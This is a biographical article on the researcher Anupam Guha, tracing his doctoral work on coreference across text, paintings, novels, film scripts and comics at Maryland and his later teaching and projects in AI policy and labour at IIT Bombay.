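# Anupam Guha: from computational linguistics to AI policy at IIT Bombay

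## Education and early career in computer science

Anupam Guha trained as a computer scientist and now studies artificial intelligence (AI) policy and the effects of AI on labour. Guha is an assistant professor at the Ashank Desai Centre for Policy Studies at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, one of 23 IITs, which are public universities of engineering and science funded by India's central government. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras in Chennai, a separate institution, also lists Guha as an Associate Faculty Fellow on its staff page *Anupam Guha*.

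Guha's degrees and current subject belong to different disciplines. Computational linguistics, also called natural language processing (NLP), is the study of human language with computer models. In the sentence "The violin fell on the tray and it broke", for example, a program has to work out whether "it" means the violin or the tray, a typical problem called coreference resolution. Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects are in a photograph or what a person in a film is doing with their hands. Political economy is a social science concerned with how ownership, work and power shape an economy. Applied to AI, it is the study of who owns and controls the systems, who works for them and who gains. Guha put the political economy of AI first in a list of research topics on *What am I working on*, an academic page from about 2023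 or 2024. The homepage that Guha kept as a doctoral student includes nothing similar.

That older homepage, which Guha last updated in December 2016, gives the fullest account of Guha's early career, and most of the other evidence also comes from Guha. The University of Maryland's own notices independently confirm the fellowship, the advisers and the examining committee. These sources are good evidence for names, dates and titles, but much weaker evidence of the work's quality or influence, because the homepage was also a job application and the university's news items are publicity. Several of the pages are nearly ten years old, and nobody has kept them current.

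### A master's degree at Georgia Tech

Guha received a master's degree (MS) from the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta in August 2010. He must have earned a first degree before that, but neither of the two homepages mentions it.

Guha's adviser at Georgia Tech was Ellen Yi-Luen Do. Emory University's *Ellen Yi-Luen Do, PhD*, a profile from Do's Georgia Tech years, describes an associate professor with posts in architecture and computing who worked on building computers into rooms and homes to support residents' health, a different field from language or vision. Do also directed the ACME Creativity Machine Group, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Ellen Yi-Luen Do*, and moved to Colorado in 2017. It is hard to tell how much Guha took part in this work, because Guha's list of publications begins in 2013, with a robotics paper from Maryland, and includes nothing written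 with Do.

### Two laboratories at Maryland

Guha earned a doctorate at the University of Maryland, College Park. In the acknowledgements of the dissertation, *Data and Methods for Reference Resolution in Different Modalities* (2017), Guha thanked colleagues from six years there, and the first course on Guha's teaching list dates from autumn 2011, so Guha probably arrived that year. There is no record of what Guha did in the months after the master's degree.

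Yiannis Aloimonos of the Computer Vision Lab advised Guha's work, and Jordan Boyd-Graber of the Computational Linguistics and Information Processing (CLIP) lab co-advised it. Boyd-Graber had moved to the University of Colorado by the time Guha finished.

The thesis titles of Aloimonos's former students give a fair idea of the vision group's work. The University of Maryland's *Alumni* lists more than forty of these students, and the early titles include "Visual navigation", "Visual interception" and "Qualitative visuo-motor coordination". Later students wrote about how to recognise what a tool is for from its shape, and how a robot might understand and then carry out what people do with their hands. Their common interest is in vision as something a moving body uses to act, rather than as a way to label stored photographs. One student had written a thesis called "A linguistic framework for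 human activity", so the idea that actions might have something like a grammar was in the group before Guha.

Researchers in the CLIP lab built statistical models that translate, search, sort or answer questions about written text. Boyd-Graber's interests included quiz questions, which are hard for a program because they describe one thing in many indirect ways.

Joint supervision mattered because Guha studied what phrases refer to. A description of a painting might mention "a skull near the bottom" and, two sentences later, "this distorted object". Working out that the two phrases refer to the same thing is a problem for computational linguistics. Finding that thing in the painting is a problem for computer vision, and a program that can do only the first cannot check its answer against the picture. On the 2016 homepage, Guha described the research as finding coreferences "of entities and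 events across modalities", where a modality is a kind of input such as text or images.

Guha published with his two advisers largely one after the other. From 2013 to 2014 he published three papers with Aloimonos, Cornelia Fermüller (a research scientist in the vision group) and the doctoral student Yezhou Yang, all on how machines could interpret manual actions. From 2015 he wrote with Boyd-Graber and people around the CLIP lab, especially the doctoral student Mohit Iyyer, on quiz questions, novels, paintings and comics. No paper on either of Guha's publication lists has both advisers as authors. His dissertation brought his work on language and vision together under one topic.

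Guha joined an existing collaboration between vision and language researchers at Maryland that already had some funding. In 2011, Yang and Ching Teo, both students of Aloimonos, won an industry award with Aloimonos and Hal Daumé III as their advisers, according to the University of Maryland's *Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship* (2011). Daumé, a language researcher, later sat on Guha's committee.

In the dissertation, Guha credited one adviser, Aloimonos, with encouraging the questioning of conventional wisdom, and another, Boyd-Graber, with teaching that one should take apart a result that looks good before being satisfied with it.

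### Teaching and candidacy

Guha's homepage lists teaching in five undergraduate courses over ten terms. The first was an introduction to computer systems in autumn 2011, which Guha helped teach again in spring 2016. In between, Guha helped teach discrete structures (the logic, sets and counting used in computer science proofs) and two courses in object-oriented programming, the second of them four times. Only image processing, in the autumns of 2013 and 2014, was close to Guha's research. The homepage does not specify Guha's role, but as a doctoral student Guha was most likely a teaching assistant, who runs discussion classes and marks work.

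The list has a gap for all of 2015. That year Guha published the first paper with Boyd-Graber and, on 15 December, passed the preliminary oral examination and advanced to candidacy. In an American doctorate, students reach this stage when a committee accepts their research plan. They then carry out the research and write the dissertation.

### The Qualcomm fellowship and "Feedback for Vision"

Two months later Guha and a fellow doctoral student, Michael Maynord, became finalists for the Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship, which the chip maker Qualcomm awards to pairs of doctoral students for a research proposal. They presented theirs on 23 and 24 March 2016 and learned in April that they had won. According to the University of Washington's *UW CSE's Hanchuan Li and Alex Mariakakis win Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship* (2016), 129 teams applied and 34 presented at the company's headquarters in San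 Diego. Eight teams won, and each received $100,000 and mentoring from Qualcomm's engineers.

The University of Maryland's *Maynord and Guha are Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship winners* (2016) gives the project's title as "Feedback for Vision" and lists Aloimonos as Guha's adviser, the computer scientist Don Perlis as Maynord's, and Fermüller as the project's. It does not describe the research, and the proposal does not seem to be public. Maynord's later work is the best guide to the idea. *PhD Defense* (Maynord, 2024), the notice for a talk on 1 May 2024, summarises Maynord's doctoral thesis, also titled "Feedback for Vision", which Aloimonos and Fermüller supervised.

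In most image-recognition networks, information runs in one direction. Early layers pick out edges and patches of colour, middle layers combine these into parts and textures, and the last layers turn the parts into a label. The results of the last layers don't affect the earlier ones. An animal's expectations, by contrast, change how it perceives a scene. This is useful when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, a shrew and a kiwi have enough in common that a program without context can confuse them.

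Maynord's answer in *Feedback for Vision* was Mid-Vision Feedback, which gives each broad context its own linear transformation. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the image in a middle layer, and *c* is the context that the system expects, the network replaces *x* with *A*<sub>c</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>c</sub> and passes the result to the later layers. This pulls the representation towards what would make sense in that context. *Mid-Vision Feedback for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maynord, Dessalene and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the training with a picture of a horse and one of a desk. Because the two come from different contexts, a penalty during training pushes their middle-layer numbers further apart, which makes it easier for the transformation to favour one context over the other. In the thesis, Maynord reported more accurate object classification on three datasets. Later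 chapters extend the idea to actions in video and to a surveillance program in which a human operator supplies the expectations, partly as English sentences.

It is unclear how much of this was in the 2016 proposal. Guha is not an author of the 2023 paper, and one of the network designs that Maynord tested, the Transformer, dates from 2017. The proposal probably included the general aim of letting high-level knowledge change low-level perception, but probably not the particular mechanism. Guha's interests could have contributed, since the mechanism works with expectations from any source, including a sentence about a scene. But no public document describes how the two students divided the work, and in the dissertation Guha credited Maynord's efforts for the award.

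### Comcast and the search for a job

Guha spent the summer of 2016 as a research intern at the Washington laboratory of Comcast, the American cable television and internet company. Guha's supervisor was Ferhan Ture, a former member of the CLIP lab, and Guha's homepage listed the subject as "vision+language+learning". Guha later wrote that a lot of the work with Ture went into the dissertation, but did not specify which parts. The most likely place is the chapter on film scripts, since it includes a test of whether a program can recommend films to viewers, a regular problem for a television company.

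The other entries for 2016 on the homepage alternate between the two fields. In April Guha presented a poster at a student colloquium on speech and language. In May Guha and Yang organised a workshop on cognitive robotics with Ulster University, and in June a paper with Iyyer and others on relationships in novels won a best paper award at a major computational linguistics conference. In November Guha had a poster on distributional semantics at a meeting on human–robot interfaces held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with the Boston Engineering Corporation. Distributional semantics represents a word's meaning by the words that tend to occur near it.

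By December Guha was looking for work. A notice at the top of the homepage says that Guha is available from autumn 2017 for jobs in "Computational Linguistics + Computer Vision" and related parts of AI and machine learning. Guha was open to a tenure-track post (the American route to a permanent professorship), a postdoctoral position or a job in industry. The notice links to statements on research, teaching and diversity. Nothing on the page mentions policy, labour or economics. Guha may have been interested in these subjects in 2016 but left them out because computer science departments do not usually hire for them. Still, the page shows that less than a year before the end of the doctorate, Guha was planning a career in technical research.

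Guha was still revising the dissertation after the department announced the defence. The University of Maryland's notice, *PhD Defense*, gives the title as "Methods for Discovering Referring Concepts Over Multiple Domains". The final title begins with the word "Data", and some of the claims in the final version are more modest. In the defence abstract, Guha claimed to have solved the coreference problem in quiz questions by adding distributional semantics to simple models, but in the final abstract Guha wrote only that the work "uses" distributional semantics. Guha also moved references to events, which the homepage had listed alongside references to people and things, to the chapter on future research. Aloimonos chaired the committee, which also included Boyd-Graber, Fermüller, Daumé and the linguist Philip Resnik, the dean's representative.

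Guha's first job after the doctorate seems to have been in industry. The alumni list of Aloimonos's group lists Guha at StreamSage, a Comcast company in Washington, along with two earlier students of the group, Jan Neumann and Xiaodong Yu. The entry is undated and long out of date, since the list includes Maynord's 2024 thesis but still has Guha at Comcast. It is reasonable evidence that Guha went there, but it does not show when the job began, what it involved or how long it lasted.

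## Doctoral research on what words and images refer to

In his early papers with Yezhou Yang and the vision group, Guha worked on getting a robot to understand what a person is doing with a tool. Guha was first author of the earliest, *Minimalist Plans for Interpreting Manipulation Actions* (2013), and Yang was first author of the two that followed. The work borrowed from linguistics by treating an action like a sentence, as something built from smaller parts. A hand takes a knife, the knife cuts the bread, and the cutting is one step in making a sandwich. The last paper, *Manipulation Action Tree Bank* (2014), is named after the tree banks of computational linguistics, which are collections of sentences with each one's grammar drawn as a tree.

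The dissertation has no chapter on hand actions. Its subject is reference, and it starts from text.

### Who "he" is

*Removing the Training Wheels* (Guha, Iyyer and colleagues, 2015) explained coreference resolution with the sentence "Monsieur Poirot assured Hastings that he ought to have faith in him". A program first has to find the mentions, the stretches of text that refer to something, which here are "Monsieur Poirot", "Hastings", "he" and "him". It then sorts them into groups, one for each person. Grammar helps a little, because "he" and "him" can't be the same man without "himself" in place of "him". If nobody else is involved, two groupings remain, one in which Hastings ought to trust Poirot and one in which Poirot ought to trust Hastings.

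Anyone who has read Agatha Christie will choose the first reading, as Guha and his co-authors did. In his dissertation, Guha reused the sentence with Marty and Doc Brown from *Back to the Future* but gave the pronouns the opposite reading, so that Marty assures Doc Brown that he, Marty, ought to have faith. This may have been a slip, but the two sentences have identical grammar, so a reader can only choose between the readings by knowing something about the characters.

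The dissertation is about cases like this, where a program needs knowledge that isn't in the text. Guha extended the problem from text to pictures, and then to abstractions such as "tragedy", which a story can evoke without using the word. Guha acknowledged that the last extension stretches the meaning of "reference". It comes close to what other researchers call topic modelling.

Guha's main complaint was that the existing datasets were too limited. In his account, the organisers of a 1995 conference on extracting information from text set narrow requirements for the task, and the datasets that followed were nearly all news. Researchers then built programs that did well on news. Other kinds of reference got little attention. For example, if one person mentions going to a Thai restaurant and another replies that "the waiter" is from their school, everyone understands which waiter, although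 no earlier phrase refers to him. Linguists call this bridging, and the two newest English datasets for it had fewer than 1,500 examples each. So Guha and his co-authors built new datasets, and most of the dissertation's experiments use them.

### Trivia questions

In 2015, the standard training data for coreference was OntoNotes, a large collection of news articles, broadcasts and blogs. Guha and colleagues argued that journalists had made this text too easy. Reporters learn to introduce everyone they mention and limit the number of people in a sentence, so readers rarely have to work out who is who.

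Quiz bowl is a trivia game in which each question is a paragraph of clues to one answer, with the hardest clues first. A question about Sherlock Holmes might first call him "he", then "this character", and mention a detective at 221B Baker Street only at the end. One question in the dataset has the answer "Brighton Rock", and its clues refer to a Canadian band, a Queen song, a Graham Greene novel and a film. One mention can also sit inside another, as in "his uncle", where the whole phrase refers to one man and "his" to another. Counting only mentions that share a referent with another mention, Guha and colleagues found 3.7 per sentence in quiz bowl and 2.1 in OntoNotes. For mentions inside other mentions, the figures were 1.16 and 0.25.

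To annotate the questions, they built a web page where players highlighted a phrase and pressed a number to assign it to a group. They advertised it to quiz bowl players before a national tournament and offered a leaderboard and prizes. Within a month, 76 people had tagged 615 questions. On a set of twenty questions, the five most active players agreed with the authors' tags 87% of the time. The final dataset has 400 questions, all on literature. The authors tagged 250 of these together. For the other 150, at least four people had given similar tags, and an author checked them. The dataset contains 9,471 mentions in about 50,000 words and is roughly a nineteenth of the size of OntoNotes.

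Tagging one question took about fifteen minutes and there were more than 7,000 to choose from, so the authors used active learning, in which a program picks the examples it would learn most from. They trained several copies of a coreference system on different parts of the tagged data, ran them all on the untagged questions, and chose the question on which the copies' results varied most. This worked better than choosing at random.

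They then tested the Berkeley system, a widely used coreference program from 2013. Their main measure, the MUC score, is based on the links between mentions. Precision (*P*) is the share of the program's links that are right, recall (*R*) is the share of the true links that it finds, and F1 combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The Berkeley system had an F1 of 66.4 on OntoNotes. When they trained it on OntoNotes and tested it on quiz bowl questions, the best version scored 38.3. Training it on quiz bowl questions raised this only to 42.4.

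Guha's own system was much simpler. It used a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the words of a sentence in sequence, to mark where each mention began and ended. This model found 69.6% of the mentions, and 76.1% of those it marked were correct. A logistic regression classifier then predicted whether pairs of mentions referred to the same thing, based on their words, their parts of speech, the distance between the mentions and the similarity of their word vectors.

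A word vector is a list of numbers computed from billions of words of text, and words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. Guha averaged the vectors of the words in each mention and compared two mentions by the cosine of the angle between their averages, which is close to 1 when the averages point in nearly the same direction. "Russian" is closer to "Dostoevsky" than to "Hemingway", so this gives the program a little knowledge of the world. Adding the comparison raised the F1 by about five points.

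With the mentions that Guha's detector found, the classifier had a MUC F1 of 67.8 and the Berkeley system 38.9. The classifier was probably better on this text, but by much less than these scores suggest. When both programs were given the correct mentions, Berkeley rose to 49.6 and the classifier, surprisingly, fell to 57.8. Guha noted in the dissertation that the detector missed almost 30% of the mentions that refer back to something, so the classifier was never tested on them in that first comparison. If those were harder than average, 67.8 is too high. Berkeley also ran with settings tuned for news, and with the correct mentions it still scored higher on four of nine measures. Berkeley's drop from 66.4 to 38.3 is the stronger result, since it shows how little of the system's success on news carried over.

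The Berkeley system's mistakes fit the argument about knowledge. In a question about the novelist Kenzaburo Oe, it grouped most of the pronouns correctly but failed to connect them with "this Japanese writer", although the question mentions samurai. Another question describes a sign announcing that a story's title figure will fly to heaven, and later gives the title, which begins with "Dragon". Linking the figure to the title requires the knowledge that dragons fly.

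Guha was first author, with Mohit Iyyer, Danny Bouman and Jordan Boyd-Graber as co-authors. In his dissertation, he described his contribution as primary, from the annotation to the experiments. He also tried word vectors on bridging, in work he had not published. The vectors helped, but his classifier scored an F1 of 30.0 at identifying which mentions were bridging, below the 42.2 of the best existing system.

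Large language models have since changed the field but haven't settled this problem. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), researchers disagree about how well these models encode coreference, and in tests where the models had to find the mentions themselves, they did better than old rule-based programs but worse than systems trained for the task.

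### Paintings

Guha moved from text to images by working with quiz bowl questions about art. With Iyyer and Boyd-Graber, he built a dataset of 128 paintings in which people outlined the objects by hand and gave each one a class, such as "person" or "statue". They also marked the groups of coreferring phrases in the questions. The task was to match a description to the right painting, and a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. This is difficult because much of a typical question is about the painter or the period rather than what the picture shows.

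Guha's method, ArtMatch, first turns each group of phrases into an averaged word vector and finds the object class with the closest vector, so a phrase about a farmhouse should end up near "building". It also looks for plurals and words about position ("bottom", "left"). It then compares the described things with the objects in each painting using bipartite matching, which pairs as many fitting items as possible while using each item at most once. ArtMatch chooses the painting with the best match. Phrases about the painter's life stay unmatched, so they have little effect on the result.

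ArtMatch identified 42.0% of the paintings using narrow object classes alone. This rose to 58.6% when Guha also used broader classes, so that near misses still counted, and to 61.7% when he added position and number. For comparison, Guha and his co-authors trained a network on the text of 503 other questions about the same paintings, with no information about what the paintings showed. The network identified 59.4%, and the two methods together identified 65.7%.

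Guha wrote that the text-only network outperformed ArtMatch, but his table shows it slightly behind. His error analysis supports the table. ArtMatch alone was right on 34 questions and the network alone on 31, a difference too small to mean much. The more interesting result is that they failed on different questions. On one about Dürer's *Melencolia I*, the network answered *Madonna with the Long Neck*, because its training questions for both works mentioned a female figure and cherubs. ArtMatch, which had no training questions, got it right from the positions of the geometric shapes.

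A larger limitation is that ArtMatch relied on people to outline and name the objects in each painting. The segmentation software of the time, trained on photographs, was reliable for only four broad classes of object in paintings, and ArtMatch did hardly better than guessing when it used that software's labels. The experiment was a good test of matching descriptions to lists of objects, but the problem of recognizing those objects automatically remained unsolved.

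In the same chapter, Guha set out a view of vision close to the subject of the Qualcomm fellowship. He ran a photograph of a camouflaged tank in a field through a segmentation program, which wrongly detected a boat, a cow and a flowerpot. People make mistakes about camouflage too, but not that combination, because they know which things tend to appear together. Guha proposed that networks should be trained to suppress low-level signals that make no sense in context, and that they could learn what does make sense from ordinary written descriptions. He did not build such a network in the dissertation.

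### Relationships in novels

In the best-known of these papers, *Feuding Families and Former Friends*, Iyyer, Guha and colleagues tried to have a program describe how the relationship between two fictional characters changes over a book, without being given a list of relationship types. Earlier work had used fixed labels such as "friend" and "foe", which suit Peter Pan and Captain Hook but not Winston and Julia in *1984*.

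They collected 1,383 novels and, for each pair of characters, took every passage of about 200 words that mentions both. This gave them 20,013 pairs and 380,408 passages. Their relationship modelling network goes through a pair's passages in order. It averages the word vectors of passage *t* into one vector, *v*<sub>t</sub>, and mixes this with vectors for the two characters and the book to get a hidden state, *h*<sub>t</sub>. From that it computes a set of weights:

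*d*<sub>t</sub> = α · softmax(*W*[*h*<sub>t</sub>; *d*<sub>t−1</sub>]) + (1 − α) · *d*<sub>t−1</sub>

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight belongs to one "descriptor", a recurring kind of content such as love or violence. The second term carries over part of the previous passage's weights, so the relationship changes gradually, and α sets how much the new passage counts. The network then rebuilds the passage as *r*<sub>t</sub> = *R*<sup>T</sup>*d*<sub>t</sub>, where each row of the matrix *R* is one descriptor, and training brings *r*<sub>t</sub> closer to *v*<sub>t</sub>. With only a few dozen descriptors for hundreds of thousands of passages, the network rebuilds them best with descriptors that recur across many books. People then named each descriptor by looking at the words nearest to it. For example, they gave the name "sadness"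 to the one nearest "regretful", "rueful" and "pity".

For Arthur and Lucy in *Dracula*, the sequence begins with love and marriage, moves to sickness and then death, and ends with murder, when Arthur drives a stake through the vampire that Lucy has become. To test such sequences more widely, Iyyer and colleagues showed people a plot summary and two timelines, one from their network and one from an older topic model that also takes order into account. The judges preferred the network's timeline for 87 of 125 pairs (69.6%), but they didn't agree with each other very strongly. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

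The paper won a best paper award at the 2016 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL). Iyyer was first author and Guha second, followed by Snigdha Chaturvedi, Boyd-Graber and Hal Daumé III. Guha said he evaluated the results and designed experiments to test whether the descriptors could separate positive from negative relationships.

### Film scripts

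Guha's dissertation includes unpublished work with Ferhan Ture of Comcast that extends this network. Guha thought it was a weakness that the original modelled relationships in isolation, since a war affects the people in it and their moods affect how they treat each other. His joint modelling network connects three copies of the original. The first models the general themes of the whole script, the second models single characters, and the third models pairs. The first two each pass a summary of the story so far to the next copy. Guha trained the network on 962 film scripts, which first needed a lot of cleaning.

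To test whether the themes were useful, he had the program recommend films with similar sequences of themes. He compared its ten suggestions for each film with the ten closest films according to viewers' ratings. The program recovered 4.1% of the ratings-based list. Random suggestions from the 943 films would recover about 1%, so the themes carried some information. By this measure the program beat one simple baseline (3.8%) and lost to the other (4.6%), although Guha wrote that it beat both. It did beat both on a second measure, which gives credit for ranking the right films higher. A stronger ratings-based method recovered 30.5%.

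Guha presented the program as useful for new films that have no ratings yet, which is reasonable, although a method based on descriptive tags recovered 26.0%. Its suggestions for *Fargo* included *The Big Lebowski*, also by the Coen brothers, and *Terminator*. The results were better for predicting genre, where the character themes alone beat both of Guha's baselines on all eight genres he tried, and the general themes had the best scores on six.

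### Comics

Hand annotation had limited the work on paintings, and comics offered far more material. For *The Amazing Mysteries of the Gutter*, which appeared at a leading computer vision conference in 2017, Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2016) built a dataset from 3,948 out-of-copyright American comic books published from 1938 to 1954. They labelled the panels on 500 pages by hand and trained a network to find the rest, which gave them about 1.2 million panels. They then used commercial software to read the 2.5 million text boxes, at a cost of $3,000.

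The "gutter" is the space between panels, where readers have to infer what happened. The authors examined 250 pairs of neighbouring panels and found that in 92.1% of panels the words and the picture depended on each other. They then set three tasks, each with three earlier panels as context. In text cloze, the model chooses which of three lines belongs in the next panel. In visual cloze, it chooses which of three pictures comes next. In character coherence, it assigns two lines of dialogue to the right speech boxes. In the hard version of the two cloze tasks, the wrong options come from nearby pages, so they have the same characters and drawing style.

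| Task | Chance | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text cloze (hard) | 33.3% | 61.0% | 84% |
| Visual cloze (hard) | 33.3% | 63.2% | 88% |
| Character coherence | 50.0% | 70.9% | 87% |

The human scores in the last column are a rough guide, because the authors themselves solved a hundred examples of each task to produce them. The gap between the models and people is still large. The models also made little use of the story. On hard text cloze, a model that saw only the current panel scored 59.6%, and adding the earlier panels raised the score by 1.4 points. Iyyer and colleagues found that the model tended to choose a line that mentioned something visible in the picture, such as a creek, whether or not anyone would say it at that moment.

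Guha was the third of seven authors, after Iyyer and Varun Manjunatha, who contributed equally. He helped build the dataset, devised the method for removing pages of advertisements and worked on the analysis of the panels. In his dissertation he proposed using the same data for the harder task of finding the characters in the pictures and working out which of them the text refers to. His example was two panels with a soldier and a mention of someone called Kurt. A reader can tell that the soldier is not Kurt, but not from the picture alone.

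Researchers still test models on this kind of problem. *ComicsPAP* (2025), a benchmark in which a model must pick the correct panel for a comic strip, is close to visual cloze. In *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (2026), Driggers-Ellis, Tibrewal and colleagues found that vision-language models show promise on comics but also describe things that aren't there, and that most research still deals with single panels rather than whole pages.

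## The move to IIT Bombay: teaching, projects and present post

By January 2020 Guha was teaching a course on AI policy at IIT Bombay. Three years earlier he had been looking for work in computational linguistics and computer vision. Apart from the undated entry for him at Comcast, he seems to have no job on record between 2017 and 2020. There also seems to be no public record of when IIT Bombay appointed him, or any printed explanation from him of why he changed fields.

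### Signs of a new interest

Three public appearances help date the change. According to a blog that announces economics seminars in Delhi, Guha gave a seminar on AI and Indian jobs on 6 February 2018 at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a research institute in New Delhi under India's Ministry of Finance. Later sources also give 2018 as the date of Prabir Purkayastha's *Artificial Intelligence*, a two-part video interview about AI as a political issue for the Indian news site Newsclick. On 15 January 2019, Guha returned to NIPFP to give a talk on power and ownership, *Critique of and Alternatives to the Extractive Imagination of AI*.

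The first of these talks came only fourteen months after the last update to the homepage where he was looking for technical jobs, and almost two years before the earliest firm evidence of him at IIT Bombay. His interest in policy therefore probably came before the post, unless he joined much earlier than the sources show.

None of the three announcements lists an employer for Guha. Newsclick introduced him as an "AI and NPL researcher", presumably meaning NLP. The seminar blog's notice for the 2019 talk lists an affiliation for the discussant, Tarunima Prabhakar of the University of California, Berkeley, but not for Guha. His affiliation may have been left out by mistake, so its absence is weak evidence that he had no academic post at the time.

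The list of his students doesn't establish the date either. It includes one from the 2019–21 master's class, but that student could have started working with him at any point in those two years.

### The Centre

IIT Bombay set up its Centre for Policy Studies, now called the Ashank Desai Centre for Policy Studies, in 2016. According to the centre, its first doctoral students arrived in autumn 2017 and its first master's students in public policy in July 2019. Its staff regard policy studies as a fairly new discipline in India. Their research topics include natural resources, public health, smart cities, the information economy and manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand from latrines and sewers.

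The Centre is part of an engineering university, alongside a design school, a business school and a centre for rural technology. In 2017 it planned to bring engineers and social scientists together on policy questions, and to work with other institutions rather than compete with them as a think tank. A computer scientist who wanted to study policy would have had an easier time there than in most economics or politics departments, where a thesis on coreference would be an unusual qualification.

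### A course in politics and Python

Guha's course was PS626, "AI, Data and Policy". gyanl, a master's student in the design school, described it in *Theory*, a page of course notes with an entry for 20 January 2020. The class met on Mondays and Thursdays for an hour and a half. Sessions alternated between the social and political side of AI and coding for machine learning in Python.

gyanl had trained as an IT engineer before moving to design, and had worked on an AI product as an intern at Microsoft in summer 2019. The internship involved questions such as whether there was enough data to train a model, and how to warn users that its suggestions might be wrong. gyanl felt held back by not being able to build a prototype. There was also a more political reason for taking the course, a growing doubt that designers could do much about social problems unless policy changed too. The alternating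 classes came as a surprise to gyanl, but in hindsight seemed the obvious way to teach the subject.

The reading list had six items:

- Vidushi Marda's paper on AI policy in India and the limits of data-driven decisions
- Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*
- the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank
- John Searle's *Mind: A Brief Introduction*
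- the two papers with Iyyer on relationships in novels and on comics

The first three give a critic's, a company's and a government's view of roughly the same problem. Searle is the philosopher best known for arguing that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding them. His book goes well with another item in the notes, a link to ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that held conversations by matching patterns in what people typed. The two Maryland papers let students read their teacher's own work, with working models and clear evidence of their errors.

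For the first class, gyanl read Marda's paper and described it as a framework for examining a machine learning system at the data, model and policy stages. gyanl then applied the framework to a recent case in which Delhi Police, during a wave of protests, had used facial recognition at a rally for Prime Minister Narendra Modi to pick out people they considered troublemakers. India's Supreme Court had recognised informational privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, but gyanl could find no clear policy on how the state may use such systems. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the class and how much from gyanl, who was also following the protests.

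No item on the list is mainly about work or wages, although Guha had been speaking on these since 2018. The list may simply be incomplete, since the notes have only one dated entry, from early in the term. The notes are also the view of one student, gyanl, who already followed Guha on Twitter and heard of the course there. The result did not count towards gyanl's degree average. The notes are good evidence of how Guha organised the course but not of how well it worked, and there is no comparable account of a later course.

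Guha divided his teaching similarly at a winter school at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore, where he gave one lecture on what AI is technically and why it needs governing, and another on the philosophical and political arguments.

### Burn scars in the Amazon

Guha continued to do some technical research after the move. In 2020 he was third of four authors on a paper, with IIT Bombay as his affiliation. *Multimodal Noisy Segmentation based fragmented burn scars identification in Amazon Rainforest* (Mohla, Mohla and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to map burnt land from satellite images with a computer program. Satyam Mohla of IIT Bombay and Sidharth Mohla of IIT Hyderabad, who both also belonged to the company Koloro Labs, contributed equally as first authors. The fourth author was Biplab Banerjee of IIT Bombay.

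Farmers in the Amazon region often burn vegetation to clear fields or renew pasture, and some of these fires spread into the forest. Much of the land is hard to reach, so satellites are the practical way to find what has burnt. But the burn scars are small and scattered, and look like other kinds of land. Labels are also scarce because an expert has to mark the scars.

The dataset had 299 pairs of images from the Landsat 8 satellite, taken in 2017 and 2018 over four Brazilian states. One image in each pair showed visible light and the other near-infrared, which healthy leaves reflect strongly and burnt ground does not. Each image was 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Brazil's National Institute for Space Research had marked the burn scars, but it missed some and marked some places that had not burnt.

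The authors used a U-Net, a type of network that other researchers had designed for medical images, where expert labels are scarce for the same reason. Its first half shrinks the image in steps, so that each number comes to summarise a larger area. The second half enlarges the result back to full size. At each step, connections carry the fine detail straight from the first half to the second, since shrinking would otherwise blur the edges of the scars. The network then estimates for each pixel a probability *p* that the land has burnt. If the label *y* is 1 for burnt and 0 for not burnt, the penalty during training is

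−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

This is close to zero when the estimate matches the label and grows quickly when the network is confident in an estimate that doesn't match. A wrong label therefore pushes the network in the wrong direction. But the network applies the same weights everywhere, so it can't easily learn a separate exception for every mistake. If most labels are right, it should learn what a burn scar usually looks like, and may then mark scars that the labellers missed.

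Mohla and colleagues showed examples where this seems to have happened. The network found small scars that had no label and left out some areas that were wrongly labelled. But they showed only a handful of pictures and judged by eye which labels were wrong. They did not report a count against a corrected set of labels.

The overall accuracy was 69.51% on the training images and 63.33% on the validation images, which the network had not trained on. These figures are hard to interpret. Some of the labels will be wrong where the network was right, which makes the score too low. But most land in a satellite image is usually unburnt. If the accuracy is the share of correct pixels, and less than about 37% of the validation area was labelled as burnt, then a program that marked nothing would have scored higher. The authors didn't report that share or the score of any other method, so their claim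 of "superior performance" has little support.

The network also marked rivers, ox-bow lakes and clouds as burn scars. The authors attributed this to the data, which had few images of these features and no labels for them. As with the dissertation's camouflaged tank, the network made little use of context, which would let anyone looking at the whole picture recognise a long winding band as a river.

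"Multimodal" in the title refers to visible and infrared light, so the paper does not involve language or continue the research on reference. As of May 2024, it is the last technical paper on the academic page. The other eight papers there are seven from the Maryland years and a 2021 workshop paper on gender and the AI industry, which Guha also wrote with Satyam Mohla.

### Funded projects

On the same page, Guha listed three recent grants:

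| Project | Funder or client | Dates | Rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Study in Intelligence: Mapping the Impact of AI on Indian Labour" | IIT Bombay seed grant | February 2021 to January 2024 | 2,000,000 |
| Study of the field for Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge in India | Digital Futures Lab | September to December 2022 | 600,000 |
| "Trust and Public AI: A Policy Analysis" | Trust Lab, IIT Bombay | August 2023 to July 2024 | 600,000 |

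The seed grant is the largest of the three and the closest to his own research. Universities use such grants to help staff start a line of work, and the title fairly summarizes what he had been talking about since 2018. The 2021 workshop paper fits the grant in subject and date, but Guha didn't connect any publication to a project, so it is unclear what the three grants produced.

The second project was a consultancy involving Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, and Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge, which aims to bring ethics and social responsibility into computing degrees. Guha's job was to survey the field in India before the programme went ahead there. He could draw on his experience with PS626, which taught some machine learning to students of policy and design.

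The third is less clear because Guha listed only its title. "Public AI" could mean AI that governments use or AI that the public owns.

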